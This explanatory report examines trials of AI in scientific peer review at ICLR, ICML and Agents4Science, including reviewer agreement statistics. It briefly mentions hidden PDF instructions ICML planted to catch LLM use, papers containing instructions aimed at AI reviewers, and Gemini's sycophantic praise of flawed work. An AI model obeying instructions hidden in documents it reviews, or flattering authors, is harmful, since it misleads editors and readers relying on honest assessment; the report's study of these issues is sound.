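| Length of the reviewer's replies | 110 | 116 | 115 | 129 |

Selection for feedback added 14 words to the average review. Reviews that reviewers updated after feedback grew by an average of 80 words, but that growth may not all be due to feedback, because reviewers in the control group also added text when they revised. Control reviews grew by 7.0 words on average, although reviewers updated only 9.4% of them. If the others did not change in length, the updated ones grew by about 74 words each. If the others grew by 2.1 words, as in the feedback group, the figure is about 54. So the agent mostly got more reviewers to revise, and it may have had only a modest effect on how much each of them wrote.

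Reviewers adopted an estimated 12,222 of the agent's 69,836 suggestions, or 17.5%. On the reviews they updated, they adopted two-thirds of the suggestions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also generated the suggestions, identified the adopted ones, and its labels matched human labels on 92% of a test sample of 222 suggestions.

Authors' rebuttals were also 48 words (6%) longer in the feedback group. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that clearer reviews made it easier for authors to respond fully. This cannot be the whole explanation, because authors also wrote 33 more words to reviewers who had ignored the feedback, and had barely changed their reviews, than to reviewers in the control group. Perhaps authors who had to answer one expanded review wrote more to every reviewer. Longer rebuttals may also just mean more work for authors.

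The feedback had little effect on scores. Reviewers who received it were slightly more likely than the control group to change at least one score, both before the rebuttals (8.1% against 7.5%) and during them (31.7% against 30.6%), but the average changes in score did not differ significantly between the two groups. Among reviewers who received feedback, those who updated their reviews raised their ratings more during the rebuttals than those who did not, but this could easily be due to differences between the people who update and those who don't.

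ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of papers with none. The difference is not statistically significant. The two groups had about 7,700 and 3,850 papers, which gives the difference a margin of error of roughly 1.8 percentage points, so the trial rules out a large effect on acceptance but not a rise of two or three points.

### Were the revised reviews better?

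In the direct test of quality, two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which. They preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Zou and Thakkar (2025) describe this in an ICLR blog post, *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, as LLM feedback improving review quality in 89% of cases.

That description is too broad, because Thakkar and colleagues took the 100 pairs only from reviews that had received three or four suggestions and whose reviewers had adopted more than 60% of them. Most reviewers who received feedback did not update their reviews at all, so the result applies to a minority who took the advice seriously. The comparison also had no control group. Reviewers who revise unprompted presumably improve their reviews most of the time too, and the same researchers could have measured this by rating some or all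 of the 2,103 updated control reviews. The 89% figure does show that these two readers seldom thought adopting the suggestions made a review worse.

The reviewers were lukewarm about the feedback. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 people who had received it and interviewed nine of them. On a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral, respondents gave the feedback 4.5 for relevance and 3.9 for being constructive. Many interviewees called it generic, and one likened it to a checklist. Another said they had added two or three sentences to a 200-word review but doubted that the advice was very useful.

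Chen and colleagues found that revisions mostly added explanation or improved the wording, and that more experienced reviewers were less likely to revise. The sample is small and made up mostly of students. It also seems to overrepresent people who engaged with the tool, since 57% said they had revised a review, about twice the rate in the trial. The typical recipient was therefore probably less interested than these respondents.

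### Why clearer reviews need not catch more errors

Zou told Stanford HAI that the experiment showed improved review quality and reviewer engagement. "Quality" here means that comments are specific and that authors can act on them. Such comments are useful, but a review can be specific and still miss a flaw that should have led to the paper's rejection.

Thakkar and colleagues designed the agent to improve the points a reviewer had already made, not to suggest new ones. If a reviewer had overlooked a wrong proof or a missing control experiment, the agent would normally not point it out. Pressing a reviewer to justify a comment might prompt a second look at the paper, but it might equally lead the reviewer to argue a mistaken criticism more persuasively.

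One of the paper's examples shows that a successful revision can involve little change. A reviewer had complained that a submission's authors applied their method only to image classification and not to other visual tasks. The agent suggested asking how the method might extend to those tasks and what challenges would arise, and the reviewer pasted in the agent's wording of both questions after the original complaint. The review became longer and gave the authors something to answer, but it identified the same weakness as before.

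Length can also mislead people who rate reviews. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, took ten reviews from NeurIPS 2022 and padded them with text that added no new information, for example by copying in the paper's abstract or repeating the summary. The average length rose from 268 words to 755. They randomly assigned 458 reviewers and area chairs to rate either the original or the padded version of one review. The padded versions scored about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. Raters also scored them 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale for how well they covered the paper.

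This bias probably matters less for the 100 ICLR pairs. The revisions there were much smaller, and the two researchers compared both versions of a review, which makes padding easier to spot. Still, their preference is a judgement about how a review reads. To find out whether feedback helps reviewers catch errors, Thakkar and colleagues would have had to plant known errors in papers and count how many each group found, or have experts grade the criticisms in random samples from both groups.

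Human reviews have room for improvement. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the experimenters had inserted.

### The ICML 2026 experiment

At ICLR, the organisers supplied the AI and decided what it would do, but reviewers can also use their own LLMs. Kim, Deng and colleagues tested what happens when a conference forbids or allows this. They worked with ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning), which in 2026 received 24,661 papers and had 17,886 reviewers. One policy banned reviewers from using LLMs, while the other let them use LLMs to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to evaluate the paper or draft the review.

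Authors could insist on the ban. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors did not, the organisers randomly assigned 10% to the ban and left the rest under the permissive policy.

| Outcome | Ban (1,686 papers) | Limited use allowed (15,191 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |
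| Area chairs' rating of reviews (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

When ICML allowed limited use of AI, reviews were about 7% longer and area chairs rated them very slightly higher. Half of the difference in ratings disappeared when Kim, Deng and colleagues adjusted for length. Decisions, scores and confidence were practically the same.

This comparison understates the contrast between the policies, because a paper in the permissive group could still have some reviewers under the ban. A second randomisation avoids this problem by assigning individual reviewers to a policy, using the 1,920 who had no preference between the two. The analysis compared reviews of the same paper across 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group. The permissive reviews were 199 characters longer. Their scores differed from the others by 0.002 points (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.07), and this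 time area chairs rated the two groups' reviews equally.

In an anonymous survey after the review process, however, 76% of reviewers who had used LLMs said that LLMs had improved their reviews. The same share said that LLMs had saved them time, which may well be true.

However, the experiment measures the effect of a policy, and many reviewers did not follow the one they were under. In the survey, 165 of the 732 reviewers who said they were under the ban (22.5%) admitted to using an LLM. Under the permissive policy, 91.5% had used one, and 36.5% reported a use that the rules explicitly prohibited, such as asking for the paper's strengths and weaknesses. Only about 7% of reviewers answered the survey, and it excluded those ICML had already caught, so true non-compliance could be higher. ICML's own check was much less sensitive, flagging about 1.5% of reviews under the ban. For this check,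 ICML hid instructions in the PDFs for any LLM to include two particular phrases in its output.

The near-zero effects are more informative the more the ban changed reviewers' behaviour. The survey suggests that LLM use differed by 69 percentage points between the policies. A detector of AI-generated text suggests a much smaller gap of 13 points among the randomised reviewers, classifying 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy. The survey relied on respondents' memory and honesty, and the detector cannot identify reviewers who used an LLM only to understand the paper.

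The policy made almost no difference to scores, which is the result that matters to a conference choosing between these two rules. The effect of using an LLM is less certain because it depends on how many reviewers changed their behaviour under the ban. If 69% did, the confidence interval implies that using an LLM moved their scores by at most about 0.1 points on average. If only 13% did, an average effect of half a point on those reviewers would still fit the data.

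Neither trial tested how people review with an LLM that openly criticises the paper. The ICLR agent did not look for new flaws, and ICML's permissive policy did not allow reviewers to ask an LLM for them. AAAI's 2026 pilot provided AI criticisms of every paper, so it had no control group. The trial NeurIPS designed for 2026 comes closer, because reviewers can question an LLM about a paper as they work. It also logs every exchange, which should show who used the provided LLM and for what. But it again relies on area chairs to rate the reviews, and the area chairs in the experiment by Goldberg and colleagues preferred padded reviews too.

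CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction, is keeping AI further from the reviews. In *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process*, Cox, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe tools that check whether submissions are complete, match papers with reviewers and help people decide which papers to reject without full review. They promise that no AI system will decide whether CHI accepts a paper.

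## How did Agents4Science 2025 review its papers?

Agents4Science 2025 gave AI a far larger role than any of these conferences did. Its papers had AI systems as lead authors, and AI reviewers rejected more than two-thirds of complete submissions without human review. Human experts reviewed the rest, and the organisers made the final selection.

### An AI as first author

James Zou and three Stanford colleagues, Owen Queen, Nitya Thakkar and Eric Sun, organised the conference with Federico Bianchi of Together AI, a cloud-computing company. It took place online on 22 October 2025, and over 1,800 people registered. The advisory board included Guido Imbens, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Carl Vondrick, a program chair of ICLR 2025.

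Almost all journals and conferences forbid authors to list an AI as a co-author. *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025), the Agents4Science website, argues that this ban gives researchers a reason to hide or play down what AI did, so nobody can study it properly. Agents4Science reversed the rule and required an AI to be the first author.

Agents4Science told authors that the AI's role should be "akin to a sole first author". The AI was supposed to do the coding, figures and writing. People could suggest ideas, check the output and give feedback, or not contribute at all. Papers that depended on laboratory experiments by humans were not eligible, so most of the work was computational. About 64% of the complete submissions were on AI and machine learning, and the next largest fields were mathematics (15 papers) and physics (10).

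### From 315 submissions to 48 accepted papers

The process took 20 days, from the submission deadline on 15 September to the decisions on 5 October. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) is the main account of it. Authors had to submit two checklists with each paper, one about methods and ethics and the other about what the AI had done. The organisers rejected 62 of the 315 submissions without review because they were incomplete.

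Three automated reviewers, built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, separately assessed each of the other 253 papers. They considered soundness, significance, clarity and originality, and gave each paper a score from 1 to 6 under the NeurIPS 2025 guidelines. Models from three companies are less likely to make the same errors than the five copies of one model in The AI Scientist's reviewer. But models from the same families also did much of the writing. Of the accepted papers, 62.5% credited a GPT model, a third credited Gemini, and a third credited Claude.

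A paper went on to the next stage if its three scores averaged at least 4.0, and 79 papers (31%) did. A paper could pass with a 6 from one model and a 3 ("borderline reject" on the NeurIPS scale) from each of the others. This matters because Gemini gave much higher scores than the other two models.

A human expert then reviewed each of the 79 papers under the same guidelines, without seeing the AI reviews. The organisers considered both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers, which is 61% of those the experts reviewed and 19% of the complete submissions. Agents4Science (2025) named three of them outstanding papers and another ten spotlights.

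This design can reveal papers the AI reviewers overrated, but not papers they underrated, because no human expert reviewed the 174 with lower scores. Having the experts also review a random sample of those 174 would have shown roughly how many good papers the AI reviewers had rejected.

Authors could not reply to their reviews or revise their papers. The organisers left out this stage to keep the process simple, but this meant that nobody could correct a reviewer's factual mistake about a low-scoring paper. *Can AI Replace Human Paper Reviewers?* (2026), an analysis of the public reviews, seems to praise one such mistake. It commends an AI reviewer for giving a paper 1 out of 6 after flagging "GPT-5-2025-08-07", which the paper cited, as a non-existent model. This is a real version of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, presumably after the reviewer's training data ended. The reviewer's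 average score identifies it as Gemini, usually the most generous of the three, so the paper had practically no chance of reaching 4.0.

### How the organisers calibrated the reviewers

All three models received the same prompt. Bianchi and colleagues developed it using anonymised papers from ICLR 2022 and ICLR 2025, along with their decisions and review scores. They ran the LLM reviewers on these papers and repeatedly adjusted the instructions to increase the correlation between their scores and the average human scores.

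*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes an AI scientist system whose developers submitted to the conference. The paper gives a slightly different account of the reviewing, in which the organisers put sample reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025 in the prompt as worked examples (*in-context learning*). The organisers' own account is presumably more reliable.

Correlation was a convenient target because ICLR scores papers from 1 to 10, while Agents4Science used 1 to 6, and correlation is unaffected by such differences of scale. But it is also unaffected by how leniently each model scores, which mattered a lot when the conference applied a fixed threshold of 4.0 to the average score. The organisers could have avoided the problem by ranking the papers separately for each model and averaging the ranks, or by adjusting each model's scores to the same average and spread.

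The calibration papers also differed from the Agents4Science submissions. Most of the calibration papers had human authors, and all were about machine learning, whereas over a third of the submissions were about other subjects. Bianchi and colleagues do not report how high the correlation was on the ICLR papers, or whether they tested the final prompt on papers they had not used to develop it. Some of the models may also have seen the ICLR 2022 decisions during training.

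### Checks on references, code and manipulation

A separate program checked the references in every submission. It extracted each reference's title and other available details and searched the web for a match. If it found none, it flagged the reference as a possible hallucination, and the organisers posted a public notice on the paper's OpenReview page with a sample of the suspect references. The program flagged no references in 111 papers (about 44%) and at least one in each of the rest.

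The share of papers that cited invented work may be lower than 56%, because a search can also fail when the program misreads the PDF or when the source is an old book or obscure report that is hard to find online. ICLR had people check every paper that its similar system flagged, but Bianchi and colleagues do not report how many of their own flags anyone confirmed.

Even a low error rate per reference can affect many papers. If the program wrongly flagged 2% of real references, a paper with 30 real references would have a 45% chance of at least one wrong flag.

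But false alarms probably don't account for all the unverified references. David Powers, a computer scientist at Flinders University who attended the conference, noted in the Science Media Centre's *EXPERT REACTION* (2025) that papers with fewer references had a lower proportion of verified ones. Random false alarms would affect the same proportion of references in short and long lists. Some authors also told the organisers that their AI had invented many references or chosen ones that were only loosely related to the topic.

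The program could also miss bad references. It would pass a real paper that does not support the claim it is cited for, and it might pass a real title with the wrong authors. The organisers' published software, *reviewing agents*, includes a light check for hallucinated references and a heavier one that also verifies the authors, but Bianchi and colleagues do not say which check produced the 44% figure.

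Invented references are also a problem at ordinary conferences. ACL (2026), a large conference on language processing, found citations to non-existent literature in over 100 papers it had already accepted. Its human reviewers had caught many other such submissions earlier but missed these.

The three AI reviewers seem to have reviewed only the text of each paper. In the usage example for *reviewing agents*, the reviewer receives just the paper's PDF. However, an AI agent did examine the submitted code. Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* page has a column for the result of an "agentic audit" of each paper's code, with a link to the full report where one is available.

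This could have been the most valuable check, but the page does not describe what the agent looked for or what counted as a pass. Bianchi and colleagues do not mention the audits, so it is unclear how many papers had problems or whether the results affected any decisions. None of the eight modules listed for *reviewing agents* audits code either.

Another program scanned the submissions for instructions aimed at the AI reviewers. It found them in two papers, and the organisers did not accept either one.

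### How much of the work did AI do?

Authors had to disclose how they divided the work between people and AI at each of four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the data, and writing. The options were A (at least 95% human), B (50–95% human), C (50–95% AI) and D (at least 95% AI).

People contributed most at the start of the research. According to Powers's notes from the opening talk, authors chose D for the hypothesis in fewer than a third of submissions, for data analysis in almost half, and for writing in over half.

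| AI's share of the work | Submissions | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| At least 95% at every stage | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| More than half at every stage | 56.7% | 55.3% |

Bianchi and colleagues take the first row as a sign that better papers tended to have more human involvement. This may be true, but the numbers are small. The 14.9% is seven papers, and we would expect about 11 if fully AI-driven papers had been accepted at the same rate as the others. A gap at least this large would occur by chance roughly one time in ten. The second row hardly changes, so papers in which AI did most of the work at every stage were accepted at about the same rate as the rest.

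Even a larger difference would not show that human help improved the papers, since researchers who stay closely involved may be more experienced or choose better questions. Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of quality because it depended first on the AI reviewers' scores.

Nobody verified the disclosures, and authors had a reason to exaggerate the AI's role because the conference required AI to lead. Andrew Lensen, an AI researcher at Victoria University of Wellington, looked at some of the accepted papers for the Science Media Centre's *First-ever research conference led by AI* and found some whose authors said they had used AI only to help design the experiments and to check grammar. Lensen called this "a bit disingenuous" and warned that it could make AI agents look more capable than they are. The figures in the table imply that over 40% of submissions had at least one stage in which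 AI did not do most of the work.

Percentages are also a poor measure of how much a human contribution mattered. One of the three outstanding papers, by the economist Min Min Fong and her colleague Abhishek Nagaraj, examined the effects of San Francisco's decision to lower towing fees for people on low incomes. In Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science* (2025), Fong recalls that the AI kept giving the wrong start date for the policy, which she discovered by checking the original source. Checking a date would be a tiny share of the work, but a study of a policy's effects can easily go wrong if it has the wrong start date.

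### The case for an open test, and the objections

The organisers said they did not know whether AI was good enough to do science and review papers, and that this was why they held the conference. They expected errors and invited other researchers to look for them in the papers and reviews, all of which are public. Smithsonian magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by A.I* reports Zou's argument that stigma leads people to hide their use of AI, and that an open study would provide real data.

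Some scientists objected to the idea of AI authors. Hussein Abbass, an AI researcher at UNSW Canberra, told the Science Media Centre that authorship requires accountability and consent, and that AI is capable of neither. Zou seems to agree about accountability. He told Stanford HAI that scientists must stand behind the work and that people must make the final editorial decisions. This is hard to reconcile with the conference's willingness to accept papers written without any human input. Ali Knott, who helped write New Zealand guidelines that rule out AI authors, was content with the conference as an experiment, but worried that journalists or the public would mistake it for a normal research conference.

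Raffaele Ciriello, an information systems researcher at the University of Sydney, thought the conference was at best a curiosity and at worst a parody of science, which he described as a human activity based on interpretation, judgement and critique. Daswin De Silva of La Trobe University would have preferred a demonstration within a human-led conference. However, the organisers had not assumed that the papers would be good science, and their stated goals included "instructive failures" as a useful result. People also presented the selected papers and answered questions about them. Ciriello's point is a good reason not to replace ordinary conferences with this one, which nobody had proposed, but a weaker reason not to run the test.

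Karin Verspoor, a computer scientist at RMIT University, questioned the reviewing itself because new research is by definition at the edge of what is known, where she considers LLMs least reliable. The human reviews were a partial safeguard, and they give her concern some support. Risa Wechsler, a Stanford astrophysicist on the advisory board, said the papers she reviewed, which the AI reviewers had scored highly, were technically correct but "neither interesting nor important". A Nobel laureate in economics was more positive about one paper, but the praise Zou quotes is also for its technical quality.

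Armin Chitizadeh, an AI ethics researcher at the University of Sydney, worried about the opposite error. Before the conference, he said that AI reviewers might fail to recognise real innovation or undervalue unconventional writing. The organisers answered that anyone could examine the public reviews, including those of rejected papers. That is true, but the experts saw only the top 79 papers, so somebody still has to check the rest. After attending, Chitizadeh said that the AI reviewers had often overlooked core ideas and concentrated on surface details. He still welcomed the conference's openness and hoped for more like it.

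James Evans, a computational social scientist at the University of Chicago, argued that LLMs are too agreeable to produce the conflict that pathbreaking work needs. That fits Gemini's reviews better than GPT-5's, which were mostly negative. But low scores alone do not refute his argument, because a review can be harsh without challenging the work.

The most useful criticism came from Matthew Gombolay, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who suggested that an existing conference should randomly assign papers to human or AI review and compare which leads to more breakthroughs. Agents4Science made no such comparison, so it cannot show whether human reviewers would have chosen a better set of papers. Gombolay's experiment would have been difficult to arrange because, as Bianchi and colleagues point out, conferences did not allow LLM reviewers. Breakthroughs can also take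 years to recognise. But the organisers could have run a smaller version by sending a random half of the 253 papers to human reviewers first.

In March 2026, Zou said that the group would host more conferences for AI agents. By early December 2026, there was no sign that a second Agents4Science had been held or scheduled. Other researchers, mainly in India, organised a similar event for July 2026, the Conference for AI Scientists (CAISc). CAISc 2026's *Call For Papers* (2026) cites Agents4Science as a foundation but gives human experts the final evaluation in both of its tracks. It also limits one track to problems whose solutions a program can verify, such as finding a denser way to pack shapes. The first test for those papers is whether the answer is correct, which doesn't require an AI reviewer's opinion.

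## How far did the Agents4Science reviewers agree with each other and with humans?

The three AI reviewers agreed moderately well on which papers were better, but not on how good the papers were. Human experts' scores were much closer to those of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 than to those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, the experts reviewed only papers that the AI panel had rated highly, so the conference provides little evidence of how well AI and human reviewers agree in general.

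### Similar rankings, different scales

On the conference's scale of 1 to 6, a 3 means "borderline reject" and a 4 "borderline accept".

| Reviewer | Average score, all reviewed papers | Highest score it gave | Mean absolute difference from the human score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 4 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 5 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 6 | 2.73 |

The averages and the differences from human scores come from Bianchi and colleagues. The highest scores come from *Can AI Replace Human Paper Reviewers?*, S. Anand's analysis of the public reviews. AI tools did most of the work on it. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, collected the reviews, ChatGPT analysed them, and Claude turned the results into slides.

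Anand's basic counts hold up fairly well. The three averages match the organisers' figures. Of the 830 reviews, 751 are by AI, which leaves 79, exactly one for each paper the experts reviewed. Three AI reviews of each of the 253 complete submissions would make 759, so a few seem to be missing. (Counts of the public papers vary too, and *Science or Slop?* (2026) found 247.)

Anand's analysis also contains clear mistakes. Anand writes that the AI reviewers assessed all 315 submissions, which would have taken 945 reviews. Anand also describes a paper with a flawed benchmark that a human scored 2 and the AI reviewers scored 6.0 on average, but by Anand's own figures the highest possible average was 5.0, from scores of 4, 5 and 6. The individual examples therefore need more caution than the counts.

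Bianchi and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.48 between pairs of AI reviewers. Correlation ignores whether one reviewer gives higher scores overall than another, so two reviewers can be perfectly correlated and still recommend different decisions. Suppose GPT-5 gave four papers scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and Gemini gave them 3, 4, 5 and 6. If papers needed at least a 4 to be accepted, one paper would be accepted on GPT-5's scores and three on Gemini's.

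Anand's headline finding is that the AI reviewers at Agents4Science "wildly disagree", based on the gap between each paper's highest and lowest AI scores, which averaged 2.4 points and was at least three points for 49% of papers. But Gemini's average score was 1.93 points above GPT-5's, so the average gap would still have been about 1.9 points if the models had ranked all the papers identically and differed only in how high they scored. Most of the average gap therefore comes from some models giving higher scores than others overall. Some disagreements were still real. For example, GPT-5 gave one paper a 1 and Gemini gave it a 6.

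The correlation of 0.48 is also well above the 0.14 that Lu and colleagues found between pairs of human reviewers at ICLR 2022. The comparison is rough, because reviewers' scores tend to correlate more strongly when papers vary more in quality, and submissions to an open experiment with AI authors may have varied a lot.

Camelo-Guerrero (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, found that a later version of Gemini, 3.1 Pro, still gave higher scores than the models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

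### How one generous reviewer could carry a paper

A paper reached a human expert only if its three scores added up to at least 12, so a 6 could make up for two 3s. Only Gemini's score could do this, because GPT-5 never gave more than 4 and Claude never gave more than 5.

But even with a 6 from Gemini, a paper needed at least 6 points in total from the other two reviewers, whose average scores add up to only 5.3. GPT-5's 3 is also less negative than it looks, because it is 0.7 points above the model's average.

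*Standardising* the scores accounts for this. For each model, the organisers would subtract the model's average score from the score it gave a paper, then divide by the standard deviation of its scores, a measure of their spread. The result shows how unusual the score is for that model. The organisers could then average each paper's three standardised scores and send the top 79 papers to the experts.

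Bianchi and colleagues do not report the standard deviations, but Anand's analysis suggests that Gemini's scores were more spread out than the other two models'. Anand found a correlation of 0.90 between Gemini's score and the average of all three. With pairwise correlations of 0.48 and equal spreads, that correlation would be √((1 + 2 × 0.48)/3), or 0.81. We would expect 0.90 if Gemini's scores were about twice as spread out as the others'. This gave Gemini more influence over the ranking, but Anand overstates it in concluding that the other two models barely mattered. Gemini's high average did not affect the ranking, because adding the same amount to every paper's score leaves the order unchanged, but it did lift more papers above the fixed cut-off.

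The following example uses the real averages and assumes standard deviations of 1 for GPT-5 and Claude and 2 for Gemini.

| Hypothetical paper | GPT-5 | Claude | Gemini | Average | Median | Average of standardised scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4.00 | 3 | 0.53 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 | 4 | 0.70 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4.00 | 4 | 0.53 |

Under the conference's rule, A and C pass and B fails. Standardising the scores puts B first, because 4 was the highest score GPT-5 gave any paper. Using the median (the middle score) with the same cut-off would pass B and C and reject A, because a paper would then need a 4 or more from at least two models.

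The median score would often have been Claude's, because GPT-5 tended to score lowest and Gemini highest. Using it would therefore have replaced Gemini's extra influence with Claude's. Fewer papers would also have passed unless the organisers lowered the cut-off from 4. Standardising the scores avoids both problems, but it gives the models equal influence whether or not they are equally good judges.

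Rescaling also cannot recover distinctions that are missing from a model's scores. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared newer models' ratings of ICLR 2026 papers with their percentiles, which place each paper relative to others. GPT-6 Astra's ratings separated accepted from rejected papers about as well as chance (AUC 0.51), but its percentiles did so fairly well (0.72). Gemini 4 Argon's AUC was 0.84 with ratings and 0.92 with percentiles. Converting a model's ratings into ranks would not change its AUC, which depends only on the order of the papers, so the percentiles must contain information that the ratings lack. A conference that wants to pick the top third of its submissions may do better to use percentiles.

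### One human score for each preselected paper

The experts were not very impressed by the papers the AI panel had chosen. Gemini's scores differed from theirs by 2.73 on average and could not exceed 6, which implies that the experts' average was about 3.3 or lower, unless they often scored papers above Gemini. A score of 3.3 is between borderline reject and borderline accept, while the AI average for each of these papers was at least 4.0. Anand puts the average gap between AI and human scores at about one point, which is consistent with these figures. But Anand also says that the AI reviewers were "almost always" more generous, which conflicts with Anand's own figure that they gave the higher score to 48% of the papers.

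This gap could arise even if the panel was no more lenient than the experts. When a conference picks papers for their high AI scores, it picks some that are good and some that the AI reviewers happened to overrate. A second set of reviewers with the same standards will usually give those papers lower scores. For example, if the panel's average and the human score had the same mean over all submissions, a standard deviation of one point each, and a correlation of 0.4, the top 31% of papers by AI score would get human scores about 0.7 points lower, on average, than their AI scores.

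Selection probably affected Gemini's result most. A paper that Gemini scored 4 could pass only if GPT-5 and Claude gave it 8 points between them, close to their joint maximum of 9, so most of the 79 papers must have had high scores from Gemini. Experts therefore had little chance to agree with Gemini about bad papers, and the difference of 2.73 may well exaggerate how far it was from human judgement overall.

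A reviewer could match the experts' scores as closely as GPT-5 and Claude did without being able to tell good papers from bad ones. If human scores on these papers had a standard deviation of one point, a program that gave every paper the experts' average score would be off by about 0.8 points, less than GPT-5's 0.91. Under the same assumption, two human reviewers with a correlation of 0.14, as at ICLR 2022, would differ by about 1.0, so GPT-5 and Claude were about as close to the expert as another human might have been. Each paper had only one human score, so the experts' disagreement with each other can't be measured.

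Correlation with the human scores would better test whether the AI reviewers could distinguish good papers from bad ones, but Bianchi and colleagues do not report it. It would also be hard to interpret, because selection narrows the range of AI scores and so weakens the correlation. If the correlation between the panel's average and the human score were 0.4 over all 253 papers, it would fall to about 0.22 among the top 31%, assuming normally distributed scores. With 79 papers, the margin of error is also about 0.22, so even a fairly useful panel's scores might appear unrelated to human judgement.

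Selection can also make the AI reviewers appear to disagree with each other. Among papers that barely passed, those with a low score from GPT-5 must have had high scores from the other two. The correlation between the models would therefore be lower on these 79 papers than on the full set.

The largest gap in the data is that no expert saw 174 of the papers. If experts would have accepted 10% of these, the AI panel rejected about 17 good papers, compared with the 48 that the conference accepted; at 1%, it rejected about two. The results are compatible with either rate, so we cannot calculate a false rejection rate or a false acceptance rate. Both require human decisions on papers the AI reviewers rejected as well as those they passed.

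### Agreement on papers that AI had not selected

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) avoided the selection problem by randomly choosing 60 ICLR 2026 papers, all of which also had human reviews. They had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review the papers using the Agents4Science prompt, adapted to ICLR's guidelines.

| Pair of reviewers | Correlation between scores |
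|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.1 and a human | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a human | 0.12 |
| Two humans, same 60 papers | 0.14 |
| Two humans, all ICLR 2026 papers | 0.18 |

The correlation between the models was almost identical to the 0.48 at Agents4Science. The correlation between models and humans was much lower than that, but so was the correlation between humans. On these papers, GPT-5.1 agreed with a human reviewer at least as well as another human did, and Claude agreed about as well as another human did.

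Low correlations between AI and human scores may mean that individual human scores are noisy, or that AI scores depend on factors that don't affect human ones. A rough calculation can separate the two explanations. Suppose each score consists of the paper's quality, measured in the same way by all reviewers, plus independent noise. The correlation between the two models should then equal the product of their correlations with humans, divided by the correlation between two humans, which gives 0.26 × 0.12 / 0.14, or 0.22. The actual correlation is 0.49, which suggests that the models' scores also share influences that human scores lack. If so, agreement between two AI reviewers provides less confirmation than agreement between two people who judge a paper separately. With only 60 papers, though, the correlations are too uncertain to support a confident conclusion.

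Newer models seem to do better. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* uses ICLR 2027 submissions to make the fair comparison that was missing from the original AI Scientist paper. It correlates a model's percentile for each paper, and one human reviewer's score, with the average score of two other human reviewers. Claude Opus 5.5 reached a correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.23 for the single human score on the same 99 papers. On another 119 papers, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra reached 0.31 and 0.32, compared with 0.14 for the single human score.

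The models were still 0.18 to 0.22 ahead after their percentiles were reduced to four levels, distributed like the human ratings, so their lead is not due only to the finer distinctions a percentile can make. The models were predicting what other reviewers would think, and their lead does not show whether they found the right faults.

### What the reviews said

The written reviews at Agents4Science provide some evidence on whether AI and human reviewers found the same faults. Bianchi and colleagues quote an AI reviewer's criticism that a public transport study had limited impact because it covered only two overlapping lines at off-peak times and used simplified models of demand. The human expert made essentially the same criticism. The two agreed about the paper's content, although narrow scope is one of the easier weaknesses to notice.

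In two other cases, AI reviewers found contradictions within a paper. One paper gave R², the share of variation that a statistical model explains, as 0.0148 in the text but 0.005 in a table. Both values are very low, but the first is about three times the second. In another paper, all three AI reviewers noticed conflicting claims about whether SV2A or GRIN2A was the best biomarker for predicting the course of a disease. One review also pointed out impossible numbers in the figure captions. A careful reader can find such errors by comparing parts of a manuscript, but would need the underlying data or code to decide which R² or biomarker was correct.

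Gemini's review of a paper on generating human-like text was much less useful. It called the work "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless" and praised its rigorous evaluation. The human reviewer complained that the paper did not explain its literature study in detail or show a complete analysis of its three datasets, and suspected that the authors had either not finished the experiments or reported only the favourable results. Bianchi and colleagues describe Gemini's praise as *sycophancy*, a tendency to flatter or agree with people instead of being honest. Nobody established whether the authors had reported selectively, but the incomplete analysis was visible in the manuscript, so Gemini should have questioned it even without the data.

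These examples show what the reviewers could do, but not how often they did it. The organisers chose them from hundreds of reviews and did not count how many AI criticisms were correct.

Trehan and Chopra (2026) chose to publish the reviews of their own accepted, AI-written paper in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, and these reviews show the same contrast. The paper's main finding was that a method for detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get an LLM to ignore its safety rules) fails. The AI reviewers gave it 4, 6 and 4, and the human expert gave it 4. The reviewer who gave the 6, apparently Gemini, found no significant weaknesses. Another AI reviewer, apparently GPT-5, and the human both wanted comparisons with other detection methods and noted that the paper offered no alternative to the failed method.

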